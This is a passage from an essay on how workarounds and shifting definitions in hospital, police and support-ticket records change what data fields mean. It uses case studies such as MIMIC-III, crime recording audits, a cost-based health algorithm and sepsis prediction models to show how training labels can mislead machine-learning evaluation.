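If all 163 managers had chosen "Printer" for their leftover questions, "Printer" would have acquired a working meaning, roughly "printers, or anything not on the list", that new managers and the helpdesk could have learned. Because the managers chose at random, neither group could learn anything from the category. A workaround can become a definition only if people repeatedly face the same situation, make the same entry each time, and have colleagues who see the entry and act on it.

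Workarounds can differ between wards of the same hospital. A nurse in Debono and colleagues' study, who moved between wards to cover shortages, explained that on each ward "you play by their rules". She might therefore sign for a dose before giving it on one ward and after giving it on the next, and a hospital-wide database would put both signatures under the same heading.

### Traces in the data

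Workarounds leave several kinds of trace in records, though few are as obvious as an empty field.

| Trace | What staff did | What a later reader might wrongly conclude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused field | Typed credit card payments into a "statistical code" field | The entry classifies the transaction | Alter |
| Dummy value | Entered a price of five dollars for free goods, because the software rejected orders for zero | The supplier charged five dollars | Alter |
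| Batch entry | Collected the barcodes from several drug packages and scanned them in one go | The patient took all the drugs at that moment | Koppel and colleagues |
| Time of typing | Gave a drug early and signed for it once the software allowed | The patient took the drug at the time of signing | Debono and colleagues |
| Wrong person | Let co-workers use a session that someone else had logged into | One employee did all the work | Alter |

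Analysts can search event logs for some of these patterns. A single five-dollar order is unremarkable, but hundreds of them from suppliers who send free samples stand out. Most of the patterns also have an innocent explanation, since a nurse might really have given four tablets at once. Shared log-ins may leave no pattern if the co-workers do similar jobs.

Correcting a false value can cause errors. Alter mentions engineering analysts who had learned from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. They got the right answers by entering the temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. If a colleague had "cleaned" the data by restoring the true values, the calculations would have been wrong again.

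### Working around a machine-learning tool

Staff also work around software that learns from data. In 2019 the auditing firm in Wolf and colleagues' study introduced a machine-learning program to compare clients' invoices, delivery notes and other documents with their revenue figures. The program accepted only PDF files and couldn't read handwriting or Cyrillic letters, and its matching rate was stuck between 80 and 90 per cent.

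Employees at the firm's service centre converted documents in other formats to PDF before uploading them. When the program missed something, they looked it up in the original. They couldn't correct a faulty report inside the program, so they exported it to Excel and typed in the missing data, sometimes adding columns and comments. The auditors then worked from a report that mixed the program's entries with ones the employees had typed in.

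This makes the program hard to evaluate, because anyone who judged it by the finished reports would give it credit for the employees' work. Someone training its replacement on the data inside the program would miss the corrections in Excel, unless staff had also added them to the list of errors they kept for training. A newer model could probably read the handwriting, which would remove one reason for the workaround, but staff would still have to correct its mistakes outside the program if the new version didn't let them edit the report.

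### The four-hour target

In 2000 England's Department of Health announced that emergency departments should admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the target at first covered 90 per cent of patients, then 98 per cent by 2005, and 95 per cent from 2010. Long waits fell considerably at first. When *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* was published, England as a whole had not met the 95 per cent target since July 2015.

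Hospitals had strong reasons to report good numbers. From 2001 the government published annual star ratings for health care organisations, and Bevan and Hood note that managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood also argue that when an organisation reports meeting a target, an outsider can't tell which of several things happened. Care may have improved all round, or it may have got worse where it wasn't measured. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or they may have missed it and hidden this by inventing data or "exploiting definitional ambiguity".

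For *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, Vezyridis and Timmons (2014) interviewed 28 staff at a large hospital in 2008. A column in the middle of the department's main computer screen turned red, amber or green according to how close each patient's stay was to four hours. One clinician described pressure to move unstable patients who needed to stay. The record could then accurately show that a patient had left on time, even though the patient should have stayed longer.

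Another clinician struggled with the categories because the department separated "minors" from "majors" but had no category for a patient with a minor injury who needed to see a doctor urgently. Staff put such patients in category 6, the ordinary category for minor injuries that a doctor would treat. If everyone did this, the working meaning of category 6 was "minor injuries for a doctor, urgent or not". Nobody gained from the entry or had any reason to hide it.

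Alter cites a review in the *British Medical Journal* of the ways hospitals improved their inspection results. One was to register ambulance patients only when staff were ready to see them, which made the recorded "arrival" later than the actual one. If an ambulance reaches the hospital at 2:00, staff register the patient at 2:50, and she leaves at 6:30, she has spent four and a half hours there, but the record shows three hours and forty minutes.

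If the whole department registers patients this way, its working meaning of "arrival time" is the time when staff were ready. But if staff rely on officials to read it as the time the patient came through the door, they are deceiving those officials, like the support manager who reports "resolved" tickets to the directors. A usage can be both a working meaning and a deception, because a team can share one meaning while expecting outsiders to assume another.

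One useful check is whether staff use the same meaning when the target isn't at stake. If a doctor asks how long a patient with chest pain has been at the hospital, a nurse will presumably count from the ambulance's arrival. In that case, staff use the later time only for the form. Another is whether staff would explain the practice to an inspector, though fear of punishment can make people hide sensible habits too. Many nurses in Debono and colleagues' study lowered their voices when they discussed workarounds, including some they thought protected patients.

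Statistics alone rarely show which use of a label is closer to the truth. Alter cites an analysis of stroke diagnoses in two New England states in the 1980s, when payment began to depend on the diagnosis. The share of strokes that doctors put in the more severe and better-paid category rose from 28 to 72 per cent. Doctors may have exaggerated after the change, or they may have been careless before it, when a vague diagnosis did not affect payment.

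Creating a new category can be less misleading than stretching an old one. A child welfare service had seven days to finish each initial assessment, often too little for complex cases, so it created a category called "Review Initial Assessment". Alter describes this as a way to hide the need for further work, and it probably did hide that need from anyone who looked only at the deadline figures. But someone who knew what the category was for could count the unfinished cases, which would have been impossible if staff had logged them as completed.

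Sometimes people work around a rule by redefining one of its terms. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, includes a study of nurses who got around the duty to report errors by redefining "error". Suppose a ward decides that a dose given an hour late doesn't count as an error. If the nurses also treat it that way when they hand over to the next shift, "error" has a narrower working meaning on that ward. If they still call it an error among themselves and stop calling it one only when a report is due, they are avoiding the report.

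## Records whose fields mean something other than their names

Interviews and ward visits can show that staff use a field in their own way, but rarely how often they do so. For a few large sets of records, researchers and inspectors have compared thousands of entries with one another or with an independent source. They found mismatches in about a fifth of cases in one Boston hospital's intensive-care data and in police records from England and Wales. A mismatch may come from staff errors, a working meaning that staff share, or an analyst's misreading of the column, and it takes further work to tell which.

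### How clerks decide the length of a pregnancy

After a birth in a California hospital, a clerk in the medical records department fills in a long form. The top part is the birth certificate, and the rest goes to the state's Office of Vital Records. One field is gestational age, the length of the pregnancy at birth. For *The Work of Reuse*, Pine, Wolf and Mazmanian studied the clerks at three hospitals in the same group. The largest had more than 5,000 obstetric patients a year and the smallest fewer than 600. The researchers observed for 40 hours, sat in on online training, and interviewed supervisors and managers.

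The clerks need only a high-school diploma, but they often have to choose between conflicting medical sources. They learned in training to pick the most accurate one and, if in doubt, to use a due date wheel, a clinical tool that dates a pregnancy from the mother's last period. One clerk said she checked the worksheet, then the electronic health record, and preferred the record if both had an answer. If the figure was "completely off", she used the wheel, which she said "trumps everything now".

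She hated this rule because mothers read the finished form and sometimes noticed that the date of their last period differed from the one they had reported. One clerk said that when a mother objected, she used the mother's date unless it implied something plainly impossible, such as a 48-week pregnancy. The field could therefore contain a figure from the medical record, the clerk's own calculation or the mother's recollection, and a reader could not tell which from the number alone.

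All the clerks had done the training, but those at the two larger hospitals regularly used the wheel to settle doubtful cases and the clerk at the smallest did not. The researchers couldn't establish why, though that hospital had no dedicated birth certificate clerk and no quality-assurance staff. One clerk's habit isn't a working meaning, but if that clerk fills in nearly every form, it will look the same in the hospital's data as a habit shared by a whole team.

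These differences began to matter more in 2012, when The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US healthcare organisations, introduced new measures of obstetric care. One counts early elective deliveries, which take place between 37 and 39 weeks without a medical reason. Hospitals' diagnosis codes didn't then include gestational age, so the measure's designers took it from birth certificates, even though they knew the data was relatively poor. For a birth near 39 weeks, an error of one day can change whether the measure counts it.

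In a training webinar that Pine and colleagues observed, the trainer described a hospital whose early elective delivery rate fell from 17 per cent to 2 per cent after inaccurate charts were removed. On those figures, the inaccurate charts accounted for nearly nine in ten of its apparent early elective deliveries. The researchers don't say that this was one of their three hospitals. The example shows that the rate can be very wrong, but a trainer has good reason to choose a striking case, so we can't infer the usual size of the error from it.

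The webinar example doesn't show how the wrong gestational ages got into the records. The trainer thought the clerk had entered the wrong age, which would make this a case of error. Someone with access to the charts could check births for which the sources disagree. Slips would match no particular source, but if a clerk always deferred to the mother, the entries would match her date every time. If several clerks did this, their practice would be a working meaning, and telling them to type more carefully wouldn't change what they entered.

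Some gaps begin in the medical record, before the form reaches the clerk. A trainer told the researchers about a clinical nurse specialist who couldn't believe that the baby's position in the womb was missing from the record as often as the clerks said. She opened the first patient's chart and found nothing about it in the doctor's note. Medical coders, whose work leads to payment, have an official way to ask doctors about such omissions, but birth certificate clerks have no standard procedure for doing so.

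### Good enough for the first use

The birth certificate entries had satisfied the vital records office for years, but they became "poor" when The Joint Commission put them to a new use. Pine and colleagues conclude that data quality must always be judged relative to a use, and that it need not be better than the current use requires.

A simplified example shows how the same errors can greatly distort one statistic while barely changing another. Suppose 1,000 women at a hospital have planned deliveries with no medical reason for the date, and 20 of them deliver before 39 weeks. The true early rate is 2 per cent. If clerks record 150 of the other pregnancies as a week shorter than they were, putting them all under 39 weeks, the early rate rises to 17 per cent, but the average recorded pregnancy is only about one day shorter. A researcher comparing average pregnancy lengths across the state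 might never notice the errors, but the accreditor would conclude that the hospital routinely delivers babies too soon.

Fields on the same form can also differ in quality, because people push for accuracy in the ones they need. California's public health agency had earlier campaigned for clerks to record diabetes more accurately, since it wanted reliable counts to protect a diabetes programme's funding. That campaign gave clerks no reason to take more care over gestational age. The quality of birth certificate data therefore depends on the field and the purpose.

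Pine and colleagues add that the errors in gestational age were found because people with a stake in the results checked them. They expect that other organisations reuse data without such checks.

### Patients who left hospital before they left intensive care

MIMIC-III is a free public database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers more than 58,000 admissions between 2001 and 2012. It had over 3,400 citations when *EHR Safari* (Boag, Oladipo and Szolovits, 2022) described how outsiders can misread it.

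Each intensive-care stay has four recorded times, which should fall in this order: the patient enters the hospital, enters intensive care, leaves intensive care and leaves the hospital. Boag and colleagues checked 57,783 stays and found this order in only 79 per cent. In 486 stays the patient was recorded as entering intensive care before the hospital, and in 11,886 the patient was recorded as leaving the hospital before intensive care.

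They think the main reason is that the hospital and the intensive-care unit each have their own paperwork for a departing patient, and two people estimating the departure time may write down different times. In nearly 3,000 of the 12,338 disordered stays, the two times were within ten minutes of each other, and in 90 per cent they were within six hours, or half a nurse's shift. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report confirming it with the staff who filled in the forms, and it fits less well for the roughly 1,200 stays with a larger discrepancy.

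The check also misses some discrepancies. If a patient goes straight home from intensive care, and the unit records the departure at 2:00 while the hospital records it at 2:10, the stay passes because the times are in the expected order. The two sets of paperwork may therefore conflict for more than 21 per cent of stays.

The records of the patients who went straight home could help to separate error from working meaning. If staff were only guessing, the unit's time should be too early about as often as it is too late. If it were nearly always twenty minutes later than the hospital's, staff in the unit might be using "time out" to mean the moment they finished the paperwork. Boag and colleagues call the discrepancies "errors", in quotation marks, and their counts don't show which explanation is right.

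Deleting every "impossible" stay would remove more than 12,000 of them. Many probably belong to patients whose two departures were really one event, including those who died in intensive care, so the deletion could distort any study of survival. The difference between leaving at 2:00 and at 2:10 may not have mattered for the nurses' own purposes.

Other oddities in the database come from software or from its curators. The hospital's record system automatically saved drafts of clinical notes, and MIMIC-III contains the drafts as well as the final versions, so each row holds one saved version of a note. A researcher who joins all of a patient's notes into one text may therefore count a single finding as many as eight times. The drafts have the same "chart time" as the finished note but different "store times", so the researcher can group notes by chart time and keep the latest version.

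The curators also changed the ages of patients aged 90 or over to about 300, because US privacy rules don't allow a dataset to reveal such rare ages. The documentation explains this, so 300 is correct under the official definition. A training program will still run without an error, and the model may learn something false about old age.

### What an empty field means

Boag and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would die within a year of leaving hospital, so that doctors could offer to discuss the care they wanted. In the data, 15.5 per cent of white patients and 15.2 per cent of Black patients had died within the year. This surprised the researchers, because many earlier studies had found worse health among Black Americans.

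MIMIC-III relied on social security records for deaths outside the hospital. A legal change, which the paper dates to 2013, stopped the social security death index from collecting deaths from state databases, and the number of deaths it captured fell by 40 per cent. A patient with an empty death date might therefore be alive, or might have died without appearing in the index.

Boag and colleagues conclude that the records missed more deaths among Black patients. Their main evidence is that, among patients with a known date of death, Black patients died sooner. That comparison includes only known deaths, so it doesn't show how many are missing from each group. Their conclusion may be right, but it needs a more direct test.

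Researchers can run such a test by matching patients against a fuller register of deaths. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* did this for people with advanced lung cancer, using the US National Death Index. Of the patients whose deaths were missing from the health-record database, 39 per cent had their last recorded activity within a month of dying. For patients on platinum chemotherapy, the missing deaths made median survival look about half a month too long. In a simulated database that captured only 63.4 per cent of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months. These errors come from incomplete collection, which hospital staff could not have fixed by filling in their own forms more carefully.

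*EHR Safari* also criticises published research that misread MIMIC-III, all of it with Boag as first author. In a 2018 paper, Boag and other colleagues compared ways of representing clinical notes for a computer. They reported that a neural network that reads words in order predicted diagnoses better than a method based on counting words, and took this as a sign that the network was better suited to clinical reasoning. But the "diagnosis" column held the preliminary diagnosis, not the final one as they had assumed. The admitting doctor usually assigned it at the start of the stay, so a model could predict it without reasoning through later events. The documentation defined the field this way and staff had used it accordingly, so the error was entirely the researchers'.

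Documentation would not have prevented the other misreading. Two papers had estimated how much patients mistrusted their doctors, partly from coded entries such as whether staff had met the family. Years later, a nurse at the hospital told the researchers that the software produced more pop-up forms than most people had time to complete. She had recorded family meetings only in her written notes, though some other nurses used the code. A missing code could therefore mean that no meeting took place or that the nurse on duty recorded it elsewhere.

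One conversation can't show whether her colleagues shared this habit, so it may have been a working meaning or a personal preference. Searching the notes could help distinguish the two. If some nurses often wrote about family meetings but never used the code, they had probably decided to record the meetings in the notes instead. If every nurse used the code some of the time, the gaps were more likely due to a lack of time. The original project included a doctor but no nurse. Boag and colleagues still expect its overall findings to hold, because it used three separate measures of mistrust, not all of which depended on these entries.

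### The hour of a blood test

A field can be accurate and still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common types of laboratory test in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. They measured how well each test predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later, and found that the timing of a test could predict survival better than its result.

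The likely reason is that hospitals do many blood tests routinely in the morning, while a doctor who orders one at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient. Boag and colleagues found a similar pattern in MIMIC-III, where most white blood cell counts taken between 4 am and 8 am were normal, and abnormal ones were noticeably more common during the rest of the day.

Even the presence of a laboratory result in a record can indicate how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest. A researcher who keeps only patients with "enough data" will therefore tend to select sicker patients.

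These patterns need not involve error or a working meaning, since the results and times can be exactly what their names describe. The extra information comes from doctors' habits of ordering tests, so it could disappear without any change to the field. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to midday, a white cell count would mean the same as before, but a model that had learned to associate early tests with healthy patients would start making mistakes.

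### Crimes that the police did not record

Police in England and Wales follow Home Office rules about when a report counts as a crime. Even without a suspect or proof, they should record an offence against an identified victim if, on the balance of probability, the reported circumstances amount to a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary.

For *Crime-recording* (2014), HMIC, the national police inspectorate, examined 6,880 reported crimes that forces should have recorded. Its auditors listened to calls from the public and read the logs so they could compare the crime records with an independent source. HMIC estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year.

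The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, has repeated the exercise several times. The estimates in HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, give these shares of crimes left unrecorded:

| Period | All crime | Violent crime | Sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19.5% | 33.1% | 25.8% |
| 2016–20 | 10.3% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| 2021–22 | 7.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
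| 2023–25 | 5.2% | 6.4% | 4.1% |

Some of the unrecorded crimes in 2014 look like simple errors. In one case, several people phoned about an assault and one of them also reported damage to his car. The police recorded the assault and missed the damage.

In other cases, staff were applying a different definition. A woman heard someone scraping at the lock of her patio door at night, and officers told her it was only a suspicious act because they couldn't know what the person had intended. A clerk at a police station said he could not record the theft of a phone without its serial number, and ignored the handbag and £40 stolen with it. In one force, an assistant chief constable who was worried about a reduction target emailed all staff telling them to investigate certain crimes before recording them. Staff who followed this instruction were using "crime" to mean a report that the police had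 checked and believed, which contradicted the national rules.

HMIC's breakdown of causes doesn't separate errors from working meanings. It attributes about half of the missing crimes to inadequate supervision, which explains why nobody corrected a decision but not why an officer made it. The route a report took is more informative. Specialist recording centres recorded 98 per cent of the crimes reported directly to them, compared with 81 per cent of those that call handlers first logged as incidents. Police recorded only 55 per cent of the crimes held in separate computer systems, which specialist units often used for cases from social services and other agencies. The recording centres mostly handled less serious cases, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a difference this large suggests that units had their own habits.

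The later improvement also partly reflects a change in the official definition. Since May 2023, when a victim reports stalking, harassment or controlling behaviour together with another crime by the same person, the police should record only one crime. HMICFRS warns that its violent crime figures from before and after this change are not directly comparable, though it attributes the rise largely to better recording.

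Police forces now also record crimes that they shouldn't. HMICFRS found that 379 of 16,257 recorded crimes, or 2.3 per cent, should not have been recorded, and that staff sometimes recorded a crime just in case. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that police forces and inspectors attribute some of this to fear of failing an inspection. If a whole force records crimes this way, its working meaning of "crime" expands to include anything an inspector might call one.

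A crime record can be adequate for investigating a burglary and still mislead as part of a national trend. HMIC compared police records with a household survey that asks victims which crimes they reported. By 2004 the police were recording more than 90 per cent of comparable crimes reported to them, but by 2012/13 only about 70 per cent. If victims had reported 1,000 crimes in each year, the police figures would have fallen from about 900 to 700 with no reduction in crime. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which removed the accreditation of police crime statistics in 2014, considers them a better indicator of police activity than of crime trends for many types of offence.

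The most persistent gap is in the code "antisocial behaviour personal", which is for incidents aimed at a particular person or group. HMICFRS reviewed 2,242 incidents that forces had closed under this code between 2021 and 2025. Forces should have recorded 777 crimes from these incidents but recorded only 403. Staff had also used the code for an accidental emergency call from someone's pocket, a neighbour's drink-driving and a broken-down car.

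HMICFRS attributes these uses to forces not understanding the code. To find out whether staff share a working meaning, a force could ask several of them to code the same fifty calls separately. Scattered answers would suggest confusion, while answers that agreed with one another but not with the rules would suggest that staff had their own definition, perhaps "nothing more for us to do". Either way, a search for harassment in the crime records alone would miss people such as a man with learning disabilities who was afraid to leave his house because youths kept throwing eggs at it. Police closed his case as antisocial behaviour and recorded no crime.

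## Training labels that do not mean what their names say

A developer might use police records like these to train a model that reads the notes of a call and decides whether they describe a crime. If officers had closed harassment cases as antisocial behaviour, the model would learn to classify harassment that way too. Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, but those records would contain the same error, so the test would count the model's repetition of it as correct.

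The name of one label can refer to three different quantities. The official label is the value a case would have under the official definition. For a support ticket, this depends on whether the customer confirmed the fix. The recorded label is the value staff entered, in this case whether the status is "Resolved". The outcome is what people who use the model care about, which here is whether the fault has gone.

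### A thousand tickets

Suppose the invented software company has 1,000 old tickets. Staff marked 800 "Resolved", 500 because the customer had confirmed the fix and 300 because the customer had stayed silent for three days. The faults in the other 200 tickets were never fixed. Assume that all 500 confirmed fixes worked.

The company builds two models, one that matches the records perfectly and marks 800 tickets resolved, and one that matches the policy perfectly and marks 500. They disagree only about the 300 silent tickets, so each scores 70 per cent against the other's standard. Each model's accuracy about whether faults were fixed depends on what happened to the silent customers.

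| Silent tickets that were really fixed | Record-copier right about the fault | Policy-follower right about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 94% | 76% |
| 150 | 85% | 85% |
| 60 | 76% | 94% |

If *f* of the silent tickets were fixed, the record-copier classifies 700 + *f* tickets correctly and the policy-follower 1,000 − *f*. The record-copier is more accurate only if *f* is above 150, and the company can't tell whether it is from the policy or the status column.

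The models also make different kinds of mistake. The record-copier marks a fault as fixed when the customer has merely given up, while the policy-follower prompts staff to call customers who are already happy. If 240 silent tickets were fixed, the record-copier is right 94 per cent of the time and the policy-follower 76 per cent. But if an overlooked fault costs the company four times as much as an unnecessary call, the record-copier's 60 mistakes cost as much as the policy-follower's 240.

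A model's accuracy against two sets of labels can differ by at most the share of cases on which the two sets disagree. The company's policy and records disagree on 30 per cent of tickets, so a model's scores against the two could differ by up to 30 percentage points.

To choose between the models, the company needs a third measurement, of the faults themselves. It could phone 100 of the 300 silent customers, chosen at random. If they all answered and 80 said the fix had worked, the total among the 300 would probably be between about 220 and 260, well above 150. But people who ignore emails may ignore the phone too. If only 40 answered, and all 40 said the fix had worked, it could have worked for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of those phoned, and the company still wouldn't know which model was better.

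### Health costs in place of health needs

A correctly recorded label can still be a poor guide to the outcome. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict the cost of a patient's care, and health systems treated the score as a measure of need.

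The researchers obtained scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared them with the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

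The averages for the whole sample help explain the result. Black patients had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They had nearly twice as many emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the low spending to unequal access to care. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

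Here the official and recorded labels agree, since "cost" meant cost and the claims data contained it. The mistake was to treat cost as a label for need. Cost was therefore a proxy rather than a working meaning, and retraining the clerks who process claims would not have fixed the mistake.

The count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness, so if Black patients had less access to care, the real gap in health could be wider than the one the researchers measured. The programme was also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and they may not be the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, but someone with six untreatable conditions might gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two badly managed ones.

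*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the algorithm, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. This seems too hard on conventional checks, since comparing scores with illness separately for each group is fairly ordinary and exposed the problem. But that comparison required data on illness, and someone had to ask whether the score measured need as well as cost.

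### One word, several kinds of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sells a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients for sepsis risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of that version that Karandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2021. According to Singh, Epic developed the model from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The label was therefore closer to "a clinician noticed sepsis, and the hospital billed for it" than to "the patient had sepsis".

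The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of two federal health agencies and applied it to nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. They measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis.

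An alert is useful to a hospital when it helps a patient whom doctors would otherwise have treated too late. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan study, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, and it missed 1,709.

Singh said of Epic, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," and did not accuse the company of miscalculating. The difference in definition probably explains only part of the fall in AUROC. The Michigan test also used a different hospital with different patients, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version have produced figures from 0.47 to 0.83.

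The lowest of those figures comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which kept the hospital and the definition the same and changed only which predictions were counted. It used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
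| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. A model with access to those orders can use the doctors' suspicions to predict the label, which researchers call label leakage. Some fall in the score is expected early in a stay, because a model has less information then. But a score of 0.47 means that the first version ranked patients no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful.

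Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a different kind of model, and hospitals train it on their own patients' data. The new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, an international consensus that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions under this definition on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the first between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to have recognised sepsis.

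The new label may have contributed to this substantial improvement, but Epic changed the model and its training at the same time. Even under a single definition, the first version's score varied by 19 points between health systems, so different definitions can't account for all the disagreement about that version.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of the model at a group of Massachusetts hospitals in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, then judged it against three official definitions on the same 198,494 visits.

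| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses an alert threshold meant to balance missed cases against false alarms. Developers trained the model on Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients better by SEP-1. A larger share of its alerts were right under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients have sepsis under that definition. Visits with an alert were about four times as likely to involve sepsis as visits picked at random under Sepsis-3, nearly six times under SEP-1 and three times under the Adult Sepsis Event. A salesperson could truthfully say that the model does best on Sepsis-3 or on SEP-1, depending on the column.

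All three definitions are official. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which reduces false positives in national case counts. Sepsis-3 uses a broader criterion for infection. A hospital that wants better SEP-1 figures may therefore need to test the same model differently from one that wants fewer deaths.

The newer label still depends partly on what doctors do. In Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and give at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having it. If the model gave that patient a high score, the evaluation would record a false alarm.

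An alert can also help create its own label. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition, and the model looks more accurate. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version arrived. This suggests that changing versions did not add to the problem, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so the check may miss an effect that both versions share. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

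### When the standard is an expert's opinion

In many tasks, developers use experts' answers as labels, which they often call "ground truth" because they treat them as correct. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows managers at a leading US hospital who were deciding whether to use five AI tools. The investigation lasted 11 months, according to *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, the researchers' summary for business readers.

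All five tools had performed well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in the hospital's own trials. The managers looked for the reason and found that the experts' labels were uncertain. The labels had captured only what Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what", the answer an expert gives, and not "know-how", the way an expert deals with uncertainty in practice.

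Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on a scan. At work, she might compare it with last year's scan, ask a colleague or order another test. If a developer shows her only the image and asks for "cancer" or "no cancer", she will choose one, and the training data will contain her choice without her doubts. Although she knows what both words mean, "cancer" in the data now means that one image looked more like cancer than not to one radiologist.

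As in the ticket case, a tool's agreement with its labels doesn't show how often it is right. If radiologists are right about 90 per cent of scans and a tool agrees with them on 95 per cent, the tool could be right about anything from 85 to 95 per cent, because either could be right about the scans on which they disagree. A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample, gives better evidence, but doctors usually order one only for patients who already look ill.

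Five tools at one hospital are too small a sample to show how often expert labels mislead buyers. The managers' disappointment also doesn't measure the tools' accuracy, since an accurate tool can still add little to what a specialist can do. The study does show that a buyer can learn a great deal by asking where the labels came from, information that the headline accuracy figure doesn't include.

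### Facts and verdicts

The wording of a question can change labellers' answers even when the evidence is the same. A developer for the shop that accepts only "unused" goods might show people photographs of returned coats and ask, "Has someone worn this?" A program could then reject every coat labelled "yes". The developer could instead give people the refund policy and ask, "Does this return break the rule?" Someone who saw light creases from ten minutes' wear might answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

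Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this difference in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They asked one group of people to label factual features of an item, such as whether a dog in a picture looked aggressive. They told a second group about a rule based on those features, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and asked whether the item broke it. The first group's labels implied more violations than the second group found. Models trained on the factual labels also gave different verdicts from models trained on the second group's judgements.

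A developer might prefer factual labels because they seem more objective and can be used for several rules at once. But going from "worn" to "breaks the rule" takes a judgement, and the developer's program makes it the same way for every coat. Shop staff who judge each return themselves can consider what the rule is meant to prevent, as they did with the leaking kettle. Their verdicts may still be wrong, since they may simply be lenient or go easier on customers they like. If the shop wants a model to predict what its staff would decide, it needs labels from people who made that decision. Factual labels are enough for a model that applies the policy literally, provided the shop has decided how much wear counts as use.

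Labelling teams often work out the details of a label's definition as they go along. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues (2021) studied teams whose labels required expert knowledge. Some teams wrote the guidelines before labelling, some revised them during the work, and others improvised. Revising a guideline can bring it closer to what the experts mean, but the team then has to go back over its earlier labels, or the same column will contain labels based on two different definitions.

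### Where developers choose the label

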